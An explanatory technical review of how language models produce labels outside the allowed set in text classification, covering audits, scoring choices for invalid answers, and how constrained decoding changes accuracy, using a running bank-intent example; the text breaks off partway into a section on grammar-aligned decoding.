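# Do prompt structure and output-format constraints stop language models from inventing labels in classification tasks?

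## How a language model assigns a label, and the ways it can fail

Text classification means sorting pieces of text into categories fixed in advance, such as complaints by department or news stories by type of event. For a long time the usual tool was a model trained for one such task on hand-sorted examples. Many people now use a large language model, a general-purpose program that continues text, by describing the categories in ordinary words and asking which one fits. This avoids the training, but unlike the older tools, a language model can answer with a category that is not on the list, two categories at once, or a paragraph of advice. People who write instructions for these models (prompts) mostly try four remedies: giving the model an identity, demanding a fixed output format, showing it worked examples, or asking it for reasons.

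Suppose a bank sorts customer messages by intent, meaning what the customer wants help with. Its **label set**, the fixed list of categories the model must choose from, contains card_late, card_lost and transfer_failed. Real banks need many more. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced Banking77, a collection of 13,083 customer-service queries with 77 intents that researchers still test on. Some of its categories are very similar. "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" belongs under Card Lost, while a message from a customer who has found a lost card and wants to use it again belongs under Link to Existing Card, though both contain the words "lost card".

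### Fixed outputs and written answers

The classifier that Casanueva and colleagues built for this task cannot name a category of its own. It turns the message into a list of numbers and passes them through a small neural network whose last layer has one output per intent. A function called softmax converts those outputs $z_1, \dots, z_{77}$ into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{77} e^{z_j}},$$

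and the intent with the highest probability wins. There is no 78th output, so the classifier can be wrong only by picking the wrong one of the 77. The price is rigidity. A question about mortgages must also land on one of the 77, and a new category needs a new output and another round of training, as Kasliwal and Singh (2026), in *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, point out from their work on classifiers at eBay.

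A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which runs from 32,000 to 262,000 tokens in the seven model families covered by Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*. The software picks one token (for classification usually the most probable), appends it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole answer $y_1 \dots y_n$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over the steps:

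$$P(y_1 \dots y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1}).$$

The label set appears in this formula only as some of the words in $x$. Suppose the model has written "card_" so far. The word "late" is a likely continuation, but "delayed" may be more likely if the customer wrote about a delay. The model may then write card_delayed, which describes the message well but doesn't match any of the bank's queues.

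The bank needs two ordinary pieces of software around the model. One inserts each message into the **prompt template**, the fixed wording and layout of the prompt. The other, the **parser**, reads a label out of the model's text so that the message can go to the right queue.

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced T5, describes a hypothetical model that outputs "hamburger" when the only labels are entailment, neutral and contradiction. Such an answer would have counted as wrong, but none of the trained T5 models produced one. However, those models had been trained separately on each task and had seen the valid labels many times. A bank that uses an off-the-shelf model skips that training and has to rely on the label list in the prompt instead.

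### Five answers to one message

A customer writes to a bank, "My new card should have come last Tuesday and there's still nothing in the post." The correct label is card_late. The bank has asked for the answer in JSON, a plain-text format that programs use to exchange data as named fields.

| Model's answer | Kind |
|---|---|
| `{"reason": "The new card has not arrived.", "label": "card_late"}` | Correct |
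| `{"reason": "The new card has not arrived.", "label": "card_lost"}` | In-set error |
| `{"reason": "The new card has not arrived.", "label": "card_delayed"}` | Invented label |
| `I'm sorry to hear that. Please check that we have your current address.` | Off-task output |
| `{"reason": "The new card has not arrived.", "label": "card_la` | Broken JSON |

An **in-set error** is a wrong answer that is in the label set. An **invented label**, also called "hallucinated" or "out-of-label", names a category that is not in the set. **Off-task output** is a response that does not give a single label, such as a refusal, a commentary or several labels together. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives an example of off-task output from a test of models coding political texts. For a manifesto passage in favour of more education funding, Mistral-7B produced "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)",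 although the prompt's definition of the welfare category excluded education.

Real outputs are messier than the table suggests. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) used language models to sort security threats to 5G networks into the six categories of a standard scheme, and reviewed every answer by hand. They found empty responses, program code with no label in it, and answers in which the explanation described one category but the final label named another. Most parsers would accept the last kind, because the final label is one of the six categories.

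JSON output can also break in several ways. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models a **schema**, a formal description of the fields and permitted values of a structured answer, and checked their answers against it. The tasks were question answering, so the exact figures may not apply to labels. Some models put prose before the JSON, and some returned the schema itself instead of an answer. The most common failure was putting the JSON inside the marks that set off a block of code in formatted text. Removing the marks made only 48.0% of the 681 affected answers pass the check. The others had a second defect, usually a text field that was too long. For the bank, an unreadable wrapper and an illegal label can occur in the same answer, so fixing the wrapper may only reveal the illegal label.

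### What the parser accepts

Whether "Card late." counts as card_late depends on the parser, and parsers vary widely in strictness. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), which tests models as reviewers of mathematics written for the proof checker Lean, uses a strict one. It trims spaces, ignores capitals, and accepts a plain-text answer only if the whole answer is "aligned" or "misaligned". Where the test calls for JSON, the parser rejects malformed JSON without trying to repair it. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how far rewording a prompt changes a model's verdicts, is similarly strict. Its parser classifies every response as a verdict, a refusal or malformed output, and never converts malformed output to the nearest label.

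Halterman and Keith were more lenient. Their prompt ended by asking for the label and no other text, but Mistral-7B wrote a label from the list, then an explanation, then a note on the explanation, so they matched only the beginning of each answer against the label list. Xu and Bouyarmane were even more lenient and used fuzzy matching, which accepts approximate spellings.

Lenient parsing can also introduce errors. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) had to search for the longest label first, because a search for "positive" also matches "very positive". In the bank example, a parser that takes the first label it finds would read "not card_late but card_lost" as card_late. A parser that uses fuzzy matching might change the invented label card_delayed to card_late. That happens to be correct, but the invented label would be missing from the statistics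 even though the model hadn't changed. Two studies with different parsers can therefore report different numbers of invented labels for identical outputs.

### Validity and accuracy

The **validity rate** is the share of responses that the parser can read as exactly one label from the label set. **Accuracy** is the share of all texts that receive the right label. Suppose the bank classifies 1,000 messages and gets 940 readable labels, 800 of them correct. The validity rate is 94% and the accuracy is 80%. Of the other 200 responses, 140 are in-set errors and 60 have no usable label.

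Some researchers leave out the 60, which raises the same model's accuracy by five points, to 85% (800 out of 940). Cook and Song count unreadable answers as wrong. *LeanReviewBench* includes them when calculating accuracy but not precision and recall, which measure false alarms and misses. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification*, classified disaster tweets and reported scores for valid outputs.

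As a compromise, Pourhanifeh and colleagues multiplied F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by one minus the share of invalid outputs. In the runs where the software always took the most probable token, one small model had the highest plain F1, 75%, but four of its six answers were invalid, so the score was based on the other two. The multiplication lowered it to 25%. Six test items are far too few to rank models, but on a test set of any size, scoring only the valid outputs can raise a model's score if its invalid outputs fall on the hard cases.

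### Four remedies in one prompt

Here is a template for the bank that contains all four remedies:

```
You are an experienced customer-service agent at a bank.

Choose the one intent that fits the customer's message:
card_late, card_lost, transfer_failed

Write one sentence giving your reason, then the intent.
Return only JSON in this form:
{"reason": "...", "label": "..."}

Examples:
"I think I left my card on the bus."
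  -> {"reason": "The customer no longer has the card.", "label": "card_lost"}
"The rent I sent on Friday came straight back."
  -> {"reason": "The payment did not go through.", "label": "transfer_failed"}

Customer's message: [MESSAGE]
```

The first line is a **role instruction**, which gives the model an identity in the hope that it will judge as a specialist would and keep to the specialist's categories. The JSON line states a simple schema, which should keep the model from adding other text around the label. The two sorted messages are **few-shot examples**, texts with their correct labels, which should show the model what an allowed answer looks like and where the boundaries between categories lie. A prompt without examples is **zero-shot**. The request for a sentence of explanation is a **reasoning request**, an instruction to write out reasons before or beside the label, in the hope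 that the model will work out what the message is about before it chooses a label.

Combinations like this are in everyday use. Kasliwal and Singh give a template with all four, which eBay used with GPT-4o to label customer messages and product reviews as training data for smaller models. Han and colleagues instead use a prompt that has a role, the label list and a JSON form, and forbids explanations. They adopted it after looser prompts often produced free text, repetitions of the tweet and labels not on the list.

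The bank's template has no **escape label**, an option such as "none of these" or "unclear" for texts that fit no category, so a customer who asks when the branch opens will get either a wrong label or an illegal one. The template may also cause **template sensitivity**, a change in results when the template changes but the task does not. For example, results may shift if the bank reorders the intents or replaces "choose" with "classify". The T5 researchers found that the exact wording of their short task prefixes had limited impact, but their models had trained on the tasks.

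A **format request** is an instruction in the prompt to answer in a given format, like the JSON line above, but nothing forces the model to follow it. **Constrained decoding** is software that, at each step of generation, blocks every token that would break a schema or lead to a label outside the allowed set. For example, after "card_" the model could continue with "late" or "lost" but not with "delayed".

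Commercial services use similar names for guarantees of different strength. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Structured Outputs*, the older JSON mode ensures only that the answer is valid JSON, so card_delayed would pass. The newer feature, Structured Outputs, also requires the answer to match the developer's schema, including any list of permitted values. Even then, the model may refuse for safety reasons, or a length limit may cut the answer off, as in the last row of the table of answers.

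### What a remedy has to achieve

Suppose one of these measures works on the bank's 60 unusable answers and every one of them becomes a label from the list. The validity rate rises from 94% to 100%. Accuracy may hardly move. If the other 940 answers stay as they were and a share $r$ of the 60 turns out correct, the new accuracy is

$$80\% + r \times 6\%.$$

The bank's accuracy rises to 86% if $r = 1$ and stays at 80% if $r = 0$, in which case all 60 become in-set errors. Picking labels at random for those 60 would add two points on average with three labels, but less than a tenth of a point with the 77 intents of Banking77. The other 940 answers may also change, for better or worse, because a new prompt alters the probabilities for every message.

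Studies of each remedy need to show whether it removes invented labels, and whether the removed cases become correct answers or wrong labels from the allowed set. The validity rate alone measures only the first. The cleanest design is Xu and Bouyarmane's, which keeps the prompt identical, turns only token blocking on or off, and reports validity and accuracy side by side. The bank's parser can raise an error when it receives card_delayed, and a clerk can then look at the message. If the model writes card_lost instead, the parser raises no error, and the bank may cancel a card that is still in the post.

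## Audits of what models output

The most direct way to measure how often models answer outside the label set is to collect their answers and sort them by kind of failure. Researchers who have done this found invalid-answer rates from 0% to 70%. The highest rates come from small models, and most of these audits cover models that are now old.

### Three political codebooks

Political scientists who sort texts write a codebook, a document that explains what belongs in each category. Halterman and Keith tested four open models on three real codebooks, covering political violence in Pakistan (12 classes), protests in the United States (8 classes) and party manifestos (142 classes). The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. Each prompt contained the whole codebook. The Pakistan prompt also called the model an expert political scientist and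 told it to use only the provided labels.

They first ran seven behavioural tests, which are small, controlled changes to the input that show whether a model follows the codebook.

| Test | What the researchers do | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal labels | Ask for an ordinary classification | Name a label from the codebook |
| Definition recovery | Use a definition from the codebook as the text | Return the label for that definition |
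| In-context examples | Use an example from the codebook as the text | Return the label given there |
| Order invariance | Reverse or shuffle the categories | Give the same labels as before |
| Exclusion criteria | Add a rule that a category does not cover texts about elephants, add a mention of elephants to the text, or do both or neither | Reject the category only when both are present |
| Generic labels | Rename the categories LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | Classify as well as before |
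| Swapped labels | Pair each name with another category's definition | Follow the definitions |

The researchers ran the tests on the Pakistan codebook only. Mistral-7B, Mistral-NeMo and Llama-3.1-8B did well on the first three tests, while OLMo did so poorly that the researchers dropped it. All four models changed some labels when the categories came in a different order. The researchers ran the last three tests only on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both did poorly on the elephant test and lost accuracy when the labels had generic or swapped names. They evidently relied on the category names as well as the definitions. Mistral-7B even scored higher with bare label names than with names and definitions, although it did best with the full codebook.

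The legal-labels test is lenient, because a model passes if any codebook label appears anywhere in its answer, even if the answer names two labels. Halterman and Keith therefore also read samples of Mistral-7B's answers. They counted an answer as non-compliant if it contained an invented label or more than one label. They did not penalize added explanations, since Mistral-7B almost always wrote one.

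| | Pakistan | US protests | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes in the codebook | 12 | 8 | 142 |
| Answers read | 24 | 50 | 62 |
| Correct | 38% | 48% | 11% |
| Non-compliant | 0% | 2% | 45% |
| Compliant, but a mistake in meaning or reasoning | 50% | 26% | 29% |

The remaining answers involved faulty human labels, damaged texts or unclear cases. Since non-compliance includes answers with multiple labels, 45% is an upper limit on the share of invented labels in the manifesto sample. Mistral-7B invented the label IMMEDIATE_PERMANENT_RESIDENCY_FOR_NEW_SPOUSES_POSITIVE for a Canadian passage on that subject, which the human coders had labeled MINORITY_GROUPS. It combined words from the passage with the "_POSITIVE" ending that many real labels have, so the invented label resembles those on the list.

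The samples are very small. If one answer in ten were non-compliant, a random sample of 24 would still contain none about 8% of the time. For the manifestos, 28 of 62 (45%) is compatible with a true rate between about 33% and 57%. The samples also overrepresent rare classes. The 24 Pakistan answers cover all 12 classes, although one class has only 30 of the 4,495 texts in that part of the data, and the 62 manifesto answers cover 50 classes. The rate over all manifesto passages could therefore be higher or lower than 45%.

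Mistral-7B's overall F1 scores were also low, at 0.53 on the Pakistan texts, 0.65 on the protests and 0.15 on the manifestos. In an early trial, Halterman and Keith nudged the models towards words that appear in the prompt, hoping to reduce invented labels. They saw very slight gains on the manifestos and none on the other two datasets. This is a weak test of constrained decoding, because the prompt also contains the text to be classified. The words "permanent residency" and "spouses" were in the Canadian passage, so the nudge would not have prevented that label.

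### Label names and training

Models can also give invalid answers when the list of classes is short. *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds* (Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy, 2023) used four open models (Flan-T5, Flan-UL2, T0 and Tk-Instruct) to label online reviews and tweets in four languages. On tasks with two or three labels, such as sentiment and hate speech, under 1% of answers were outside the label set, compared with 13% when the models sorted reviews into five topics. By model, the rate was 1% for the two Flan models and about 2% for the others.

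Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues attribute the 13% to the larger number of classes and their more descriptive names. The names probably matter more, since five classes is a small number and Mistral-7B had only one non-compliant answer in 50 with eight protest classes. The English topics were car lights, fashion accessories, pets, domestic appliances and hotels. Given a review of earrings, a model could easily write "jewellery", which describes them better than "fashion accessories" but isn't on the list. There are few natural alternatives to "positive" and "negative". The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies used different models and prompts.

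A model trained on the label set invents labels much less often. Kasliwal and Singh trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 eBay conversations, using 112 topics. It produced labels outside the list for 100 of 39,172 test messages (0.26%), and most of these were plausible names such as "shipping-issue". Halterman and Keith didn't report non-compliance after training, but training on human-coded texts raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.53 to 0.82 on the Pakistan texts and from 0.15 to 0.38 on the manifestos.

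### Newer models

Audits of models from 2025 and 2026 find far fewer invalid answers. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models how responsible or blameworthy a character in a short story was, with four possible labels: high, medium, low and no. One of their four prompts asked for the answer alone, and the other three asked for some kind of reasoning first. Their parser found a valid label in 98.49% of all outputs. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.5 and the small open model Gemma3-4B gave a valid label every time.

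Some other small models gave fewer valid answers when the prompt asked for reasoning. On the responsibility questions, Llama-3.1-8B always gave a valid answer to the direct prompt, but did so only 87.83% of the time when asked to think step by step. InternLM2.5-1.8B's lowest rate on the blame questions was 81.61%, with a prompt that asked it to reconsider its first answer.

The 98.49% figure probably overstates how well the models did. The parser looked for a valid label in the marked box where the prompt asked for the answer. If it found none, it took the last label word anywhere in the output. One of the labels is "no", also a very common English word, so a response that broke off after "there is no evidence that he knew" would count as a valid "no". An invented label such as "moderate" could also go uncounted if a label word appeared elsewhere in the output.

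The models almost always gave valid labels but often disagreed with the human experts, so for this task, choosing the wrong valid label was a far larger problem than inventing one. The nine commercial models chose the experts' label 54.50% of the time for responsibility and 52.59% for blame. Llama-3.2-1B gave a valid answer to every direct prompt, yet its accuracy on responsibility across the four prompts was about 14%, below the 25% expected from picking one of the four labels at random.

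Verma (2026), covering nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, is the most detailed audit of failures to follow a schema given only in the prompt. It collected 1,326 failures. The main analysis excludes pilot runs and prompt variations, leaving 1,126 failures in 3,997 attempts. Of these, 681 were JSON inside code-block marks, 263 were texts over the length limit and 126 were identifiers that broke a required pattern. The other 56 were 38 copies of the schema, 9 answers that began with prose, 8 values outside a permitted list and one empty answer.

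The tasks were question answering, but the first step included two small classifications. The model had to sort each entity into one of five types, such as person or place, and the question into one of seven types, such as "who" or "why". All 8 off-list values came from the 973 first attempts at this step, a rate of 0.8%. Code-block marks could have hidden more, since a strict parser stops at the marks. But when Verma removed the marks and checked again, none of the main errors that remained was an off-list value.

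A program sorted the failures, and Verma checked its results twice. He first labelled 144 failures with the program's answers on the screen and agreed with 97.2% of them. He then labelled 100 new failures without seeing the program's answers, and agreement fell to 69%. The lower figure understates the program's accuracy, because in 18 of the 31 disagreements Verma could not tell by eye that a text was over the limit, which a program can determine by counting. The blind check did not cover off-list values, because all 8 were already in the first sample, but a program can identify these exactly too.

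Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, and excluding it lowers the failure rate from 28.2% to 9.3% of attempts. The overall rate mostly reflects this one model putting JSON in a code block.

### What researchers do with invalid answers

Studies differ in how they score the invalid answers that an audit finds. Yu and colleagues discard them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which tests models on sorting scanned documents into sixteen categories, counts them as errors. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues replace them with the most common class for the task.

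Others ask the model again. In *Label-Free Node Classification on Graphs with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2023) used a model to label items in a network, such as products. When the model gave a label outside the list, they showed it the earlier answer, asked for a correction and raised the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. Repeating the same prompt rarely helps if the software always takes the most probable token, because the model will normally give the same answer.

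Verma's pipeline sent the error message back to the model and allowed up to three more attempts. Of 704 failed first attempts, 679 eventually passed. He had no comparison group that retried without the message, so it isn't clear how much the message helped. The message was also incomplete in 354 of 1,101 retries, where it reported only unreadable JSON although the text inside the code block also broke another rule.

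A parser can also replace an invalid answer with the nearest real label. The simplest version ignores capitals and spaces, as the document study does. Another converts each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the real label whose embedding is closest. An engineer can also leave the list of labels out of the prompt, let a cheap model make up a category and then look for the nearest real one. Matching by meaning should work for card_delayed, which is close to card_late, but it is less likely to work for the Canadian spouses, since the invented label has little in common with MINORITY_GROUPS. Matching by spelling can also produce errors. In one case Mistral-7B answered COUNTER_PROTEST and Halterman and Keith's parser recorded PROTEST.

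These choices can change a score by several points. Suppose a model labels 1,000 texts and gives 900 valid answers, 720 of them correct.

| Treatment of the 100 invalid answers | Correct | Out of | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 720 | 900 | 80% |
| Count them as errors | 720 | 1,000 | 72% |
| Fill in the commonest class, right for 30 | 750 | 1,000 | 75% |
| Retry until valid, right for 50 | 770 | 1,000 | 77% |

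As with the bank's 60 unusable answers, the accuracy over all texts depends on how many of the repaired answers are right. Here it lies between 72% and 82%, whichever repair is used. The 80% accuracy from discarding unusable answers covers only the 900 texts that the model labelled. Another model that labelled all 1,000 texts and got 780 right would score 78% and look worse, although it would have labelled 60 more texts correctly.

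Filling in the most common class also requires the researcher to know which class that is, and someone with unlabelled texts usually doesn't. It distorts the totals too. In the example, it would wrongly add 70 texts to the largest category, which matters if the purpose is to count the texts in each category.

The effect also appears in published results. For Llama-3.1-8B, Yu and colleagues report 36.07% accuracy on the responsibility questions with the direct prompt and 39.90% with step-by-step reasoning. Those figures exclude invalid answers, which the model never gave with the direct prompt but gave 12.17% of the time with reasoning. Counting them as errors lowers the accuracy with reasoning to $0.8783 \times 39.90\% \approx 35.0\%$, about one point below the direct prompt. On the blame questions, the model gave fewer invalid answers, and reasoning still does better after the correction,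 at 35.5% against 30.15% for the direct prompt.

### Which part of the prompt is to blame

An audit that uses one prompt cannot show which part of the prompt caused a failure. The manifesto task had 142 classes and the Pakistan task had 12. The manifesto codebook was also longer, at 3,910 words against 1,614, and had no worked examples, while the Pakistan codebook had positive and negative ones. The manifesto texts were sentence fragments, and the Pakistan texts were short summaries of events. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap between 45% and 0%.

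Comparing prompts helps only if the comparison is fair and the count of failures is complete. Verma tried two other prompts on Claude Haiku 4.5, one with stricter wording and one with examples of correct and incorrect formatting. The share of attempts with code-block marks fell from 49.0% to 33.9% with the stricter wording and to 25.0% with the examples. With the examples, recorded failures for excessive length rose from 14.4% to 22.7%, but these figures left out answers that were both too long and inside code blocks, which were common under the original prompt. With those included, the rate was 37.8% before and 36.9% after. Verma ran the new prompts after the original one and on fewer questions, so he draws no conclusion about which prompt is better.

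Pourhanifeh and colleagues compared prompts with and without a chat template, the developer's standard layout for conversations. They concluded that templates generally help models keep to the requested format. For Llama-3.2-1B, with some randomness in token choice, the template cut invalid answers from 26.67% to 10% when the prompt had no examples, but raised them from 16.67% to 70% when it had examples. Each figure comes from 60 answers, ten for each of the same six texts, and six texts are too few to tell whether templates and examples interact in this way.

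## What blocking invalid tokens guarantees

Constrained decoding changes only which tokens the software can pick, not the prompt, so we can work out much of its effect without running experiments.

### From a label list to a mask

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Constrained decoding adds three operations. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a listed label, given the text so far. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. This is the mask. Then it rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and picks a token as usual. If $A_t$ is the set of permitted tokens at step $t$, the new probabilities are

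$$p_{\text{mask}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{Z_t} & \text{if } y_t \in A_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v \in A_t} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text written so far. $Z_t$ is the probability that the model had already given to permitted tokens. If it is 1, the mask changes nothing.

The method works with both greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. It needs the probability of every token, so *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) ruled out commercial services such as OpenAI's, which did not give users those numbers. Customers of these services now rely on the provider's own version of the method.

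For a list of labels, the software can keep track of the permitted tokens with a prefix tree, which stores the shared beginning of several labels only once. The bank's three labels make this tree:

```
start
 ├─ card_l
 │    ├─ ate ─ end
 │    └─ ost ─ end
 └─ transfer_failed ─ end
```

The software allows a token only if all its characters follow a path in the tree. At the start, "card" and "transfer" are allowed. After "card", the token "_late" is allowed, but "_delayed" leaves the tree and "_lately" runs past the end of a label. After "card_late", the model can only end its answer. Xu and Bouyarmane built such a tree from 1,000 made-up names of software tools. It allowed only 72 of the model's roughly 151,000 tokens at the start, and about three on average after two characters.

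Long lists can be a problem for general-purpose software, which takes longer to prepare the mask as the list grows. Xu and Bouyarmane put OpenAI's limit at 1,000 permitted values and Google Gemini's at about 120. Gemini's limit would be too low for the 142 classes of the manifesto codebook. Preparing their own tree for 10,000 labels took less than a tenth of a second.

### One message and four possible answers

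Suppose a customer's new card is late and the model can give four answers, one of them an invented label. Each answer is a single token, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Answer | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| card late | 0.30 | 0.500 |
| card lost | 0.25 | 0.417 |
| transfer failed | 0.05 | 0.083 |
| delivery problem (invented) | 0.40 | 0 |

The permitted answers had a total probability of 0.60, so the mask divides each one's probability by 0.60. If the software samples, then out of 100 such messages without the mask, it would label 30 correctly, give 30 a wrong but permitted label, and invent labels for the other 40. With the mask, it would label 50 correctly and give 50 a wrong but permitted label. The mask therefore replaces 40 invented labels, which a parser could detect, with 20 correct answers and 20 errors that a parser could not detect.

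The split between correct and incorrect labels depends on how the model ranks the listed labels. If "transfer failed" were the right label, the mask would raise the number of correct answers only from 5 to about 8, and nearly 37 of the 40 visible failures would become wrong labels from the list.

The bank may also be worse off with the mask, even if the mask makes the model more accurate. If a clerk reads the 40 messages with invented labels and sorts them correctly, the model and the clerk together get 70 out of 100 right, compared with 50 for the model with the mask. The masked probabilities also don't show how badly the listed labels fitted. If the model had given "delivery problem" a probability of 0.90 and divided the rest in the same proportions, the right-hand column would be identical. A bank that runs its own model could record $Z_t$ and send messages with a low value to the clerk.

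### Why expected accuracy cannot fall

In the example, the right answer became more likely. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions the mask can never make it less likely. Let the right answer $Y^*$ consist of the tokens $s^*_1, \dots, s^*_T$, and let $R$ be any reasoning that the model has already written. Without the mask, the probability of writing $Y^*$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The mask divides each of those probabilities by the $Z_t$ for that step, so

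$$P_{\text{mask}}(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq P(Y^* \mid x, R).$$

Every $Z_t$ is greater than 0 and at most 1, so dividing the probability of writing the right answer by these values cannot lower it. That probability is the expected accuracy for a single text, so the expected accuracy averaged over a dataset cannot fall either. Expected accuracy rises whenever the mask removes some probability at any step in writing the right answer.

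The proof needs four conditions:

- The prompt is the same with and without the mask. If an engineer also adds a schema to the prompt, the probabilities $p$ change before the mask has done anything. Much of the dispute over whether JSON harms reasoning turns on this difference.
- The reasoning $R$ is the same. A mask that also restricts the reasoning may lead the model to a better or a worse answer. When Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", it usually helped on mathematics problems, but it lowered one model's score on a set of competition problems by 6.6 points.
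- The scoring is the same, and it accepts only answers that the mask permits. If the parser accepts JSON inside code-block marks but the mask forbids them, the mask can remove answers that would have counted as right.
- The mask permits the right answer. If the right label is missing from the list, or if no listed label fits the text, its probability becomes zero.

These conditions are easy to break by accident. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that masking lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points on average even when the prompt was unchanged. However, the second and third conditions did not hold, because their mask also covered the reasoning and their scorer searched for an answer in outputs it could not parse.

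### Tests on puzzles and one test on labels

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten solved problems, and the eleventh only extracted answers from reasoning that other models had written. The problems were school and competition mathematics, and a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of four names, or eight in a harder version. The researchers used the same prompt throughout and compared no mask, a mask for format only, and a mask for both format and validity. In the four-name puzzle, validity meant that the answer had to be exactly four letters.

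The largest gain from blocking invalid answers was 17.4 percentage points, for Llama3-8B on the four-name puzzles. The model reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. It solved 53.6% of the puzzles with no mask or with only the format mask, and 71.0% when invalid answers were also blocked. Qwen3.5-27B already solved 94.7% with the format mask, and blocking invalid answers added one point.

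Individual answers show where such gains come from. In one case, the model without the mask correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". With the mask, it could not stop after three letters and wrote "oyaa". In another case, the model put spaces between the letters, which the mask prevented. A parser that deletes spaces would have fixed the second answer without a mask, but not the first.

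Some of the gains from the format mask were much larger. When Gemma2-9B had to put both its reasoning and its answer in JSON, it scored 0% on the school mathematics problems without a mask, because almost none of its answers parsed, and 86.7% with the format and validity masks. Nguyen and colleagues counted JSON inside code-block marks as a failure, so the gain would probably be smaller with a parser that strips the marks.

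Some answers also failed to parse under the format mask. On the eight-name puzzle, the mask raised the share of Qwen3.5-27B's JSON answers that parsed from 82.4% to 93.8%. The rest probably hit the 600-token limit before the JSON was complete, because the mask allows any text in the "reason" field and cannot make the model finish it. When the model wrote only the short answer in a second call under the mask, every answer parsed.

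It is unclear how much of this applies to classification. The rule about four letters gave the models a hint about the answer, whereas a label list in the prompt already gives them the same information as the mask. In the paper's only labelling test, which was small, four Qwen models sorted film reviews as positive or negative. A mask that permitted only those two words raised one model's accuracy from 94.6% to 94.8% and left the other three unchanged, apparently because the models almost never gave any other answer.

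In a second version of that test, the prompt still asked for "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask permitted only ten substitutes, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, even though the researchers counted the substitutes as correct. The bank could make a milder form of this mistake by listing "late card" in its prompt and "card late" in its mask.

### Labels of more than one token

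Most labels are longer than one token, and then the mask has a side effect. Suppose the bank's list contains only "card lost" and "transfer failed", and each word is one token. The model assigns probability 0.6 to starting with "card" and 0.4 to starting with "transfer". After "card", it assigns 0.1 to "lost" and 0.9 to "arrival", which is not on the list. After "transfer", it assigns 0.9 to "failed" and 0.1 to "pending", which is also not on the list.

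Both first words can lead to a listed label, so the mask leaves them at 0.6 and 0.4. After "card" the mask allows only "lost", so its probability rises from 0.1 to 1. The model therefore answers "card lost" 60% of the time. An alternative is to condition on whole labels, which means dropping the invalid complete answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. This gives "card lost" a probability of only $0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36) \approx 0.143$.

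| Answer | No mask | Token-by-token mask | Conditioning on whole labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| card lost | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.143 |
| transfer failed | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.857 |
| card arrival (invented) | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| transfer pending (invented) | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The model gives "transfer failed" six times the probability of "card lost", but with the mask it outputs "card lost" more often. This happens because the mask moves an invented label's probability to listed labels that begin the same way. Here, the invented label "card arrival" has a probability of 0.54, and all of it goes to "card lost".

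This is consistent with the proof because neither listed label became less likely. But if "transfer failed" is the correct label, the mask raises expected accuracy only from 36% to 40%, while conditioning on whole labels would raise it to 85.7%.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without a mask, it produced one about 90% of the time. They then added a mask that permitted only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. The model began with 0 about half the time, which forced it to output 00000, and the share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%.

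That experiment doesn't contradict the proof, because it breaks one of the proof's conditions. The prompt allowed strings of any length that end in 1, but the mask removed most of them.

The two methods would give the same results if every label were a single token and the model always ended its answer after that token. The bank could use the letters A, B and C as labels. But generic label names lowered accuracy in Halterman and Keith's tests, so this change may lower the bank's accuracy too.

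### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues call the task of sampling from the second distribution, in which valid answers keep the relative probabilities that the model gave them, **grammar-aligned decoding**. A grammar here is a set of rules that defines which outputs are valid, and a label list is a very simple one. To get the right distribution while still writing one token at a time, the software has to weight each token by the chance that the model, if left alone, would go on to complete a valid answer:

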